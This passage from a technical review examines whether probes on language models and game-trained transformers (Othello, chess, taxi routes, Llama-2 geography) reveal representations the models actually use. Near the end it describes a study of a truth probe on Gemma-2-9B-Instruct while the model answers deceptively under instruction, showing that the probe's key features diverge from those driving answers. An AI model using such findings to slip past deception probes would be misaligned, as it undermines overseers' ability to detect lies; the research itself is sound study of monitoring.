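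The weekday result may not apply to places, because days of the week are a discrete set, while towns fill much of the space between two cities. Karkada and colleagues found that Wikipedia vectors for all 365 dates of the year, each treated as a single word, filled in the calendar loop. Still, the weekday result is a reason not to assume that every point on a fitted curve or map is a meaningful position. For example, a point between the activations for Paris and Lyon may not represent any place between the two cities.

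### A mesh of reference points

Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture of a hierarchical mesh lies between labels and a continuous map. In one dimension, suppose the model has two reference points at latitudes $p$ and $q$, and represents a town at latitude $x$ between them with the weights

$$w_p = \frac{q - x}{q - p}, \qquad w_q = \frac{x - p}{q - p}.$$

Suppose a model represents a town's latitude as weights on two reference points, at 40 and 50 degrees. A town at 43 degrees has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so a linear probe that has learned the two latitudes computes 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 50 = 43, the town's exact latitude. If the model instead gave all the weight to the nearer point, the weights would only identify the town's region, and the probe would predict the same latitude for every town near 40 degrees.

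Even such labels can give a high $R^2$. If $N$ equal regions divide the range from −1 to 1 and the probe predicts the midpoint of each, $R^2$ is $1 - 1/N^2$. The table compares this value with the $R^2$ for the sine waves in the joined case.

| Number of waves or regions | Sine waves, $R^2$ | Regional labels, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
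| 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A score of about 0.9 could come from a stored number, seven waves, three or four labels, or a mesh. Held-out scores within regions can distinguish labels from the other three, and Barenholtz's results within countries suggest that Llama-2-7B has something finer than country labels. Held-out scores can't distinguish a mesh from waves, because enough waves can add up to a peak around any point, and enough of these peaks can add up to a wave. An unpenalized linear probe scores the same on two sets of features if every feature in each set is a weighted sum of features in the other.

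Gurnee and Tegmark propose using sparse autoencoders to look for the model's own coordinates, instead of fitting latitude and longitude. If the model uses a mesh, the autoencoder should find features that are active only near particular places. The feature for southern Italy that De Sabbata and colleagues found in Mistral-7B looks like one. But sparse autoencoders are trained to keep most features inactive on any given input, and Engels and colleagues argue that this tends to split a circle into many separate features. A smooth map could be split in the same way, so local features are only weak evidence that the model uses a mesh.

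Gurnee and Tegmark also suggest probing a model at different stages of training. If the model learns labels first and later arranges them by location, the geometry might appear at a recognizable point or develop gradually.

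## Models trained on games and routes, where the true state is known

In ordinary text, many things can reveal a town's location, including the spelling of its name, the language around it and sometimes its printed coordinates. Researchers can avoid these complications by training a small model from scratch on a closed world such as a board game. The rules determine the position of the pieces after every move, so researchers always know the true state, but the training data list only the moves. The board also determines which moves are legal, so researchers who edit the network's representation of the board can work out in advance how its predictions should change. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for similar reasons.

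### Reading the board in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript records where the players placed their discs, but a disc may have changed colour several times since.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to continue transcripts of Othello games. The network starts with a random vector for each of the 60 playable squares, so its design contains no information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. A second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To rule out memorization,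 Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that never used one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network's error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
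| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

A linear probe could reach an error rate of about 23% without detecting any colours. Always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so about 47% of squares hold a disc. A probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours to the rest at random would be wrong on half of the discs, or about 23.5% of all squares. Whether a square is empty is easy to extract because it depends only on whether the square's name appears in the transcript. The nonlinear probe did detect the colours, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

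In a plot of the probes' weights for the 64 squares, the points for trained networks formed a rough grid like the board. An untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, so a map-like picture of a probe's weights by itself is weak evidence of a world representation.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the decoded state of one square and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. If $x$ is an activation, $B'$ the altered board and $\mathcal{L}$ the error of the probe's reading of $x$ measured against $B'$, they repeatedly applied

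$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step moves the activation towards one from which the probe reads the altered board. Later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still carry the old board, so the researchers repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen one onwards.

If $N$ moves are legal on the altered board, the error count is the number of illegal moves in the network's top $N$ predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Each wrong prediction therefore counts twice. Over 1,000 test positions, the average was 0.12 errors after the edit and 2.68 without it. This is about one wrong move in every 17 positions after the edit, compared with 1.3 wrong moves per position without it.

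In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board. The network's predictions averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network cannot have learned the right moves for these boards from games containing them, so it must compute moves from the squares. The edit used only the probe's reading of the board and contained no information about which moves are legal.

### Mine and yours

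Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could accurately decode the board state from the same network when they labelled discs "mine" (the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent) instead of "black" and "white". Accuracy in the best layer rose from 75.0% with the original labels to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of a nonlinear probe on the original labels.

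The change makes a difference because the two sets of labels are related by multiplication. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $s$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is

$$c = s\,m.$$

If the activation stores $m$ and $s$ along separate directions, a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum of them, $am + bs + k$. When the four combinations of $m$ and $s$ are equally common, the best weights are all zero, because a disc that is "mine" is black half the time. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two numbers, so it can recover the colour.

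In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels for a model that predicts Othello moves, because the rule for trapping the opponent's discs is then the same on every turn. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A linear probe may fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even when the network stores the information linearly. A probe for longitude in degrees could fail for the same reason if a model arranges places in a ring.

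An unremarkable score can also look like partial success. Garg reran the Othello probes and compared them with a predictor that uses only where the players placed their discs and ignores every change of colour. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, below this predictor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network keeps track of the changes. If $F$ is the predictor's accuracy and $P$ the probe's, the share of the remaining room that the probe fills is

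$$\frac{P - F}{1 - F}.$$

The share is −0.30 for the black-and-white probe, which implies that $F$ is about 80%. The share is 0.92 for the linear probe with "mine" and "theirs", which scored 98.6%.

Using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" also made the model's representation of the board easier to edit. Adding a single vector in one of these directions to the activations at each layer worked as well as Li and colleagues' repeated steps. The average error was 0.10 for changing a disc's colour and 0.02 for removing a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit.

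### What else the Othello network does

The network's representation of the board does not account for everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often decode all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. The pattern held when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions late in the game, with an average error of 0.11 compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves, perhaps including simple rules that work when few squares are empty.

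OthelloGPT cannot update the board one move at a time within a single pass, because that would take about 60 layers. It must instead infer each disc's colour from the moves in parallel, which is compatible with using a collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier work found linearly decodable board states even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, though deeper ones represented the board better. A decodable board shows what the network computes, but the network may compute it quite differently from a program written to play the game.

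Most of this work used one small network, but *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello, including Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It checked whether the models recovered the layout of the board, up to a relabelling, instead of relying on the usual probes, and it presents the results as more direct support for the Othello findings.

### Chess from human games

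Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the network trained on championship games, so it was unclear whether only training on random games produces a usable board representation. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship network had seen too few games. He trained two small transformers on the text of 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. The larger made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

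A linear probe on this network classified each square as empty or as holding one of 12 kinds of piece. It was right for 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the probe would get the whole board right about 77% of the time, since $0.996^{64} \approx 0.77$.

Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square. Without the edit, only 40.5% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board, mostly because it still moved the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%. The edit could also blur the network's representation of other pieces, so the direction for one square was not fully separate from those for its neighbours.

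The network also encodes the players' skill, which is not recorded in the transcripts. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. In games that started from 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" vector raised the network's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess engine, from 16.7% to 43.2%. Skill is more like latitude than the board state is, because it is a single quantity on a scale. The result also shows that a network trained on human data can represent and use something that affects the next character only indirectly.

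### A map of Manhattan

A legal next move is weak evidence that a network tracks the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a simplified Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

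"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the network recognizes the continuations that are legal after only one of them. Neither test requires access to the activations.

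They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consists of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks. The table also includes results for their linear probe for the taxi's current intersection.

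| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered streets | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

A probe could locate the taxi in all three trained networks, yet none of them reliably treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. Detours exposed this weakness in the network trained on shortest routes. It completed 99% of its journeys without detours, but only 66% when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, and 6% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still completed 93% when they replaced half of its turns.

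They also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. A map reconstructed from true routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

The compression test is strict, however. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and the pair failed if even one continuation was acceptable after one route but not the other. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, a pair would pass with probability $0.977^{30} \approx 0.50$, which is the random-walk network's score.

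On the same tests, Li and colleagues' Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and almost perfectly on distinction, while their network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. The tests therefore support the Othello result for the random-game network, on which the interventions were most studied.

### An accurate map behind inaccurate routes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, analyzed the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion about its map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations recorded there and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A ridge probe trained on 80% of these directions predicted the latitude and longitude of the remaining intersections with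 an $R^2$ of 0.988.

To test whether the network uses its position, they replaced the direction for one intersection with the direction for another, where both intersections were one move from the destination. In 200 test cases, the network chose the right move for the new position 93.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for edits with random intersections. Edits with directions from a linear probe succeeded at most 59.0% of the time, although the probe identified intersections with 98.1% accuracy. The direction that best predicts a property may not be the one the network uses, so a failed edit with a probe's direction is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

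Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad routes to interference between the directions that represent intersections. The directions for 4,516 intersections overlap because 90% of their variance lies in 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current position is weak, the signal for another intersection can exceed it and lead the model to predict a turn that does not exist. This happens mainly on long journeys unlike those in training. In the test used to draw the map, the destination was typically 32 moves away, compared with nine in training.

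In all 146 pairs of routes examined from the compression test, including the 94 that failed, the activations after both routes indicated the same, correct intersection. Reinforcing the correct position during the test raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691, so interference accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Their results are consistent with Vafa and colleagues' conclusion for the networks trained on shortest routes, where only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections reached 90% accuracy. The earlier probe averages of 0.91 and 0.92 were taken over examples rather than intersections, so they could be high even if the networks represent many intersections badly.

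The random-walk network uses the identity of its current intersection and a separate representation of the direction to its destination. The probe results do not show that it uses latitude and longitude. A linear probe recovers these coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.988, but they might be a by-product of the network giving nearby intersections similar directions in activation space. A probe on an untrained network with the same design reached about 0.5, presumably because the averaged activations at an intersection already reflect the starts and destinations of the rides that pass through it.

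### Orbits and new tasks

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argue that a network with a world model should use it when learning something new. To test this in Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained an Othello transformer further on a few labelled examples and examined its predictions for other game transcripts. If the transformer used the board state, it should predict the same label for two transcripts that lead to the same board. It scored 0.703 on this measure, no better than the 0.708 scored by a transformer with no earlier training on Othello.

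In the 2025 study, when Othello networks were trained further to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. Networks trained on next moves may therefore group together boards that permit the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, which represented intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions but still distinguished the intersections within each group. Interventions show what a network uses for its original task, and further training shows what it uses for a new one, so a network can pass one test and fail the other. The Othello networks in the 2025 study were also weaker players, whose top predicted move was legal about 90% of the time.

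Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the next position with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They trained it further to predict the force on each planet, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found five unrelated formulas for five samples of solar systems, one of them $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities.

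*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes part of the failure to a poor spatial map. The network divides each coordinate into thousands of tokens, and a linear probe on their vectors recovered $x$ and $y$ with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, close to the 0.88 for the world map in Llama-2-7B. Better training settings produced a more accurate map. At an $R^2$ of 0.86, the typical error is $\sqrt{1-0.86}$, or 37% of the coordinate's standard deviation. That may be small enough to tell Europe from Asia, but it is far too large for calculating a force that depends on $1/r^2$.

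### Cities without names

Some recent studies use map data with the experimental control that games allow. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses the coordinates of 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones, projected onto a plane. Each city's name is a random number, so spelling, language and culture give no clue to its location. The study leaves the invented cities out of the initial training to test how a network handles new places. Early experiments used positions on a sphere, but the study switched to a plane because linear probes can read flat coordinates cleanly.

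*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) trains six-layer transformers on statements about these cities, such as the distance between two of them, without ever giving a coordinate. Such statements can determine a map. If a city at position $z$ lies at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from cities at $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$d_1^2 - d_2^2 = \|p_1\|^2 - \|p_2\|^2 - 2z^\top(p_1 - p_2),$$

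which is linear in $z$. The 5,175 cities have about 13.4 million pairwise distances but only 10,350 coordinates, so storing positions is far more economical than storing the distances.

The study repeats the training 278 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Its main finding is that the representation a network happens to learn determines how well it generalizes after further training. Probing a single trained model may therefore reveal little about the representations its training data generally produce.

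One control leaves out every statement that relates the Americas to the rest of the world. The distances within each half could still determine an accurate map of that half, but nothing would determine how the two maps fit together. A probe trained on one half could then fail on the other even if both maps were perfect. This is another reason why a probe's failure on a continent missing from its training data doesn't prove that a language model has only regional labels.

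### What carries over to ordinary text

The game networks show that training on next-token prediction can produce more than surface associations. A fixed vector for a move cannot encode whether the disc on that square is now black or white, and edits to the activations show that the networks use the information that the probes decode. But a city's latitude never changes, so a static word vector can encode it, and this remains a serious alternative explanation when a probe decodes latitude from a language model.

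Predicting moves in a game also depends much more on the underlying state than predicting text does. Othello-GPT could hardly avoid illegal moves without information about the discs' colours, but predicting the next word rarely requires a town's latitude. Successful edits to Othello-GPT's activations therefore don't imply that Llama-2 uses the coordinates that probes can decode from it.

The networks trained on random games and random walks learned more coherent states than those trained on championship games or shortest routes, probably because random data cover more of what can happen. Ordinary text, like the championship games, records what people choose to do. Karvonen's chess results suggest that enough human data can make up for this narrower coverage, at least in a world with a few fixed rules.

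Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on general language models from 2023 and 2024, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. The taxi network shows that a network can be inconsistent in this way even when it represents the state correctly. Outside researchers cannot check whether GPT-4 represents the seating correctly, because OpenAI has not released its weights.

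## Whether language models use the coordinates that probes find

When researchers edit the decoded board in an Othello network, the network's predicted moves change to match. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, but few concern geography or dates. Some test much more directly than others whether the model uses a coordinate.

### Deleting a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured how much a model relies on a property by deleting it from the activations. The method starts with a linear probe for the property. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the deletion subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it:

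$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

The probe's weighted sum is now 0 for every input, because $w^\top h' = w^\top h - w^\top h$. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the method trains one on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats. If the model's predictions then get worse, the model was using something that the deletion removed.

Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT to test, for example, whether it relies on part-of-speech information to predict words. They found that how well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for the task. Ravichander and colleagues had already found that networks encode properties that are useless for their training task. The BERT result means that researchers also can't use probe scores to rank properties by importance.

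Latitude is hard to delete on its own, because a city's country predicts its latitude well. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Canby and colleagues, who require an intervention to be complete, so that none of the property remains, and selective, so that unrelated information survives. A complete deletion of latitude has to delete the country too. If the model then failed to name a city's neighbours, the missing country could explain the failure.

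### Steering, swapping and silencing

Steering adds a direction to the activation instead of removing one:

$$h' = h + \alpha w,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If adding a latitude direction to the activation for Lyon made a model name towns further north, later layers would have to respond to that direction. They might not rely on it in ordinary text, however, and a large enough push in almost any direction will change the output. A steering experiment therefore needs a comparison with random directions of the same length.

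Swapping, usually called activation patching, copies an activation from one prompt into another. The model computed both activations from real text, so the copied one is not an artificial value. But the activation for Osaka contains everything the model has retrieved about Osaka. Putting it in place of Lyon's would change an answer about distance even in a model with no coordinates at all. A narrower swap transfers only the decoded coordinate:

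$$h'_{\text{Lyon}} = h_{\text{Lyon}} + \big(w^\top h_{\text{Osaka}} - w^\top h_{\text{Lyon}}\big)\,w.$$

The probe now outputs Osaka's latitude, while the activation keeps its Lyon values in every direction at right angles to $w$. The drawback is that this combination may never occur in practice.

Researchers can also intervene on a single neuron. Each neuron in an MLP adds a vector of output weights to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activity. Setting the activity to 0 removes that contribution, and fixing it at another value steers the model along that vector. This direction comes from the model's own weights instead of a regression fitted by researchers. But if setting a neuron's activity to 0 has no effect, the model may still use the information, because other neurons can carry it too.

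### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found neurons that were fairly good probes by themselves and responded to every type of place or work in the datasets. They call these neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned and uses spatial and temporal features, because only next-token prediction shaped the neurons' weights.

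Space neurons partly answer the worry that the map comes from the probe's labels, because training fixed the neurons' weights before any researcher supplied a coordinate. The labels only helped Gurnee and Tegmark decide which neurons to examine. But a neuron that detects Europe or the tropics would also correlate with latitude and could be mistaken for a space neuron.

To test directly whether the model uses what probes find, Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. Each prompt named a work and its creator and ended "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They fixed the neuron's activity at a range of values on every token and tracked the probabilities of the five likeliest next tokens. Changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade for all three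 works they tried, a famous song, a film and a book. For comparison, they also fixed the activity of nine other neurons from the same layer.

This is good evidence that the neuron can affect a predicted date, but it comes from only three works, and the other neurons were not chosen for a similar influence on numbers. A neuron that shifted any predicted digits, not just those in dates, might have produced the same result. Pinning a neuron that tracks quantities other than time would have been a stricter control.

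Gurnee and Tegmark also silenced two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B read Wikipedia articles about places and artworks. They recorded where the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, rose most. The table summarizes the ten largest increases for each neuron.

| Silenced neuron | Largest rise in loss | The ten predictions that suffered most |
|---|---|---|
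| Space, layer 20, number 7573 | 2.11 | seven climate codes, two temperatures, one month |
| Space, layer 20, number 7423 | 1.97 | "Europe" five times, "Western", "Southern", two years, one other word |
| Time, layer 18, number 9387 | 2.25 | nine titles of songs and albums, one name |
| Time, layer 19, number 3610 | 1.08 | seven titles, two years, one name |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 2.11 means the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about eight. But these are the worst cases in a large body of text, and Gurnee and Tegmark do not report the average effect or the ten worst cases for an ordinary neuron. The lists are still informative because their contents are consistent. It would be odd for an arbitrary neuron's ten worst cases all to concern climate.

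Their contents also suggest that these neurons encode less than a coordinate. All seven climate codes belong to the tropical class of the Köppen system, so the neuron could be a detector for tropical climates. The second space neuron looks like a label for Europe. The neuron that shifted decades when pinned mostly affected titles when silenced. That might reflect a link between an artist's period and the titles of their work, but it isn't what one would expect of a neuron that only supplies dates.

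The four neurons therefore show that Llama-2-7B uses some features that vary with location and date. They can't show whether the model uses the whole coordinate that a probe decodes, or how much its predictions depend on that coordinate. Gurnee and Tegmark write that they "barely scratched the surface" of how the model uses its representations.

### Moving cities towards their true positions

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to supply the causal evidence they thought Gurnee and Tegmark's paper lacked. They used DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than two billion parameters. They trained probes on cities in 100 countries, then changed the activations in small steps to move each city's decoded position towards its true one, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello boards.

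In one test, a classifier learned to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Edits to an earlier layer made the classifier more accurate when they moved cities' decoded positions towards their true positions and less accurate when they moved them away, while random noise made no difference. Moving Tokyo's decoded position to Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer.

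The random noise is a useful control, but the classifier is also a probe. Chen and colleagues trained it to predict countries, so it would learn to use a decodable latitude even if GPT-Neo never used it. The test shows that an edit in the middle of the network persists to the last layer, where a second probe can detect it.

Their other test used GPT-Neo's own predictions. They gave it a city and its district followed by "is located in the country of", edited the layer 12 activation at the end of the city's name, and checked which token it predicted next. The table gives the changes after 80 steps. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right token is among the model's five most likely predictions, and the logit is the model's raw score for the right token.

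| Direction of the edit | Accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Logit of the correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true position | +0.0018 | +0.0035 | +0.0118 |
| Away from the true position | −0.4959 | −0.6984 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-Neo uses the spatial information. They suggest that the edits towards the truth helped little because the model was already close to its best. But accuracy fell by 0.4959 to almost nothing, so the model must initially have been right about only half of the cities, which left plenty of room to improve.

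The collapse has an explanation that doesn't involve geography. Take a linear probe for latitude with weights $w$, and let $e = w^\top h - y$ be its error on a city at latitude $y$. The gradient of the squared error is $2ew$, so a step of size $\alpha$ towards or away from the true position changes the error to

$$e' = e\,(1 - c) \quad\text{or}\quad e' = e\,(1 + c), \qquad c = 2\alpha\|w\|^2.$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.05 and the probe is wrong by 5 degrees. After 80 steps towards the truth, the error is $5 \times 0.95^{80} \approx 0.08$ degrees. After 80 steps away from it, the error is $5 \times 1.05^{80} \approx 248$ degrees, far beyond either pole. Each edit is proportional to the current error, so edits towards the truth shrink and edits away from it grow. The real step sizes and probes would give different numbers but a similar asymmetry.

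Edits in the wrong direction can therefore produce activations that no text would produce, and a disturbance that large could ruin the answer whatever its direction. Adding noise of the same size would have tested this, but Chen and colleagues report that control only for the classifier. The edit towards the truth is more informative, and it gained about two correct answers per thousand cities. They repeated it 100 times with different random seeds and got almost the same gain, so the effect seems real but tiny.

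A tiny effect doesn't rule out that GPT-Neo uses coordinates. The model may have retrieved the country before layer 12, or the probe may already have been so accurate that the edits changed little. It would have been more revealing to change Tokyo's coordinates to those of Buenos Aires and check whether GPT-Neo itself answered "Argentina".

### Birth years, objects and routes

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions along which quantities such as birth year and population increase, though not necessarily in equal steps. When they moved a person's activation along the birth-year direction, the models gave later birth years for that person. This is closer than Chen and colleagues' result to the evidence one would want for latitude, because the answers moved along a scale in the expected order.

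Changing a model's answer about a person's birth year by shifting the direction that encodes it is evidence about that fact only. If the model used the direction as part of a timeline, the shift should also change its answers to other questions, such as whether the person could have met Napoleon. Likewise, shifting a city's latitude should change answers about its climate, its neighbours and the length of its summer days.

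Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that described arrangements of objects, such as a cup above a table. They found directions for six spatial relations, asked the model where an object was, and added one of the directions at the final token before it answered. They counted a success when the answer contained the relation they added.

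| Relation added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall rate was 74.3%, and Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the spatial representation. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, failed 95 times. The main results also don't include a comparison with random directions.

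A more basic problem is that the added direction could just make a word more likely. Language models compute each word's score from the activation at the final token, and the direction for "left" comes from activations on sentences about things on the left. Adding it just before the answer may raise the score for "left" without changing any internal representation of where the cup is. A stronger test would shift the cup's position where the prompt mentions the cup, then ask a question whose answer contains none of the steered words, such as which object is nearest the cup.

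*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* includes a better-controlled experiment on routes described in text. The experiment replaced activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ones that represented a different position along the route, and the model's answers shifted towards the route that this position implied. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers. The paper also used a sparse autoencoder to identify spatial features. Removing these features lowered accuracy on routes by 14.5%, while removing features unrelated to space made almost no difference.

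The paper describes the spatial information as only "weakly integrated" into the models' answers, since it fades before the last layers and different tasks rely on mostly different features. Probes decoded the relative positions of objects about equally well from the two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but Llama answered 4% of the English questions correctly and Qwen 49%. The questions were multiple choice, so 4% is far worse than guessing. Llama may have failed to give its answers in the required form, in which case its low score is little evidence of how it uses spatial information.

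The results for compass directions are even harder to interpret. Probes could barely decode which way a traveller was facing, yet removing the supposed direction features lowered accuracy by 29%. No model exceeded 28% accuracy on this task, so the 29% must be a proportional drop, to about 20% at most. The models might be using information that a linear probe can't find, but they were close to guessing even before any features were removed.

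### Counting characters in a line

The fullest account of how a language model uses a quantity comes from a study of line breaking rather than geography. In 2025, Gurnee and others at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters since the last break, although it receives tokens of varying length rather than individual characters.

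The character count lies along a curve that occupies a few dimensions of the residual stream, with the kind of ripples that Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts. The line width lies along a similar curve. Attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two line up when the count approaches the width. The result indicates how many characters are left on the line, which the model compares with the length of the next word. When the researchers changed the count in the activations, the predicted line breaks changed too.

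A linear probe could also have decoded the count, but it would not have revealed the curve or the comparison with the width. The researchers could trace the whole computation partly because a line break depends on the count in a known way. Few predictions in ordinary text depend so strictly on a town's latitude, so the same analysis is harder for maps.

### How interventions mislead

A linear probe's weights specify how to compute a quantity from an activation, and they may differ from the direction in which the model encodes that quantity. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is a city's latitude plus a disturbance $s$, which might reflect the language of the text, and the second is $s$ alone. A probe recovers the latitude exactly by subtracting the second entry from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But latitude affects only the first entry, so the model encodes it along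 $(1, 0)$.

To raise the probe's reading by 10 degrees along these weights, a researcher adds 5 to the first entry and subtracts 5 from the second. A later layer that reads only the first entry receives half the intended change. Another layer that reads the language from the second entry receives an altered value, although the researcher meant to change only the latitude. Editing along a probe's direction can therefore understate how much the model uses a coordinate and also disturb something else. This may be why Beckmann and colleagues had more success in their taxi network with directions from averaged activations than with directions from a probe.

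Tiwari and colleagues measured the gap between what a probe reads and what a model uses. Their subject was a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, applied while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder and ranked the features in two ways. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ its activity, the rankings used

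$$|w^\top d_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{the average of } \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|,$$

where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $M$ is the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". A high value on the left means that the feature strongly affects the probe's reading, and a high value on the right means that a small change in the feature strongly affects the model's answer.

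Of the 100 features that mattered most for the probe's reading, only 12 were among the 100 that mattered most for the model's answer. Tiwari and colleagues then removed features in groups of equal size. Removing features that were high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading the most.

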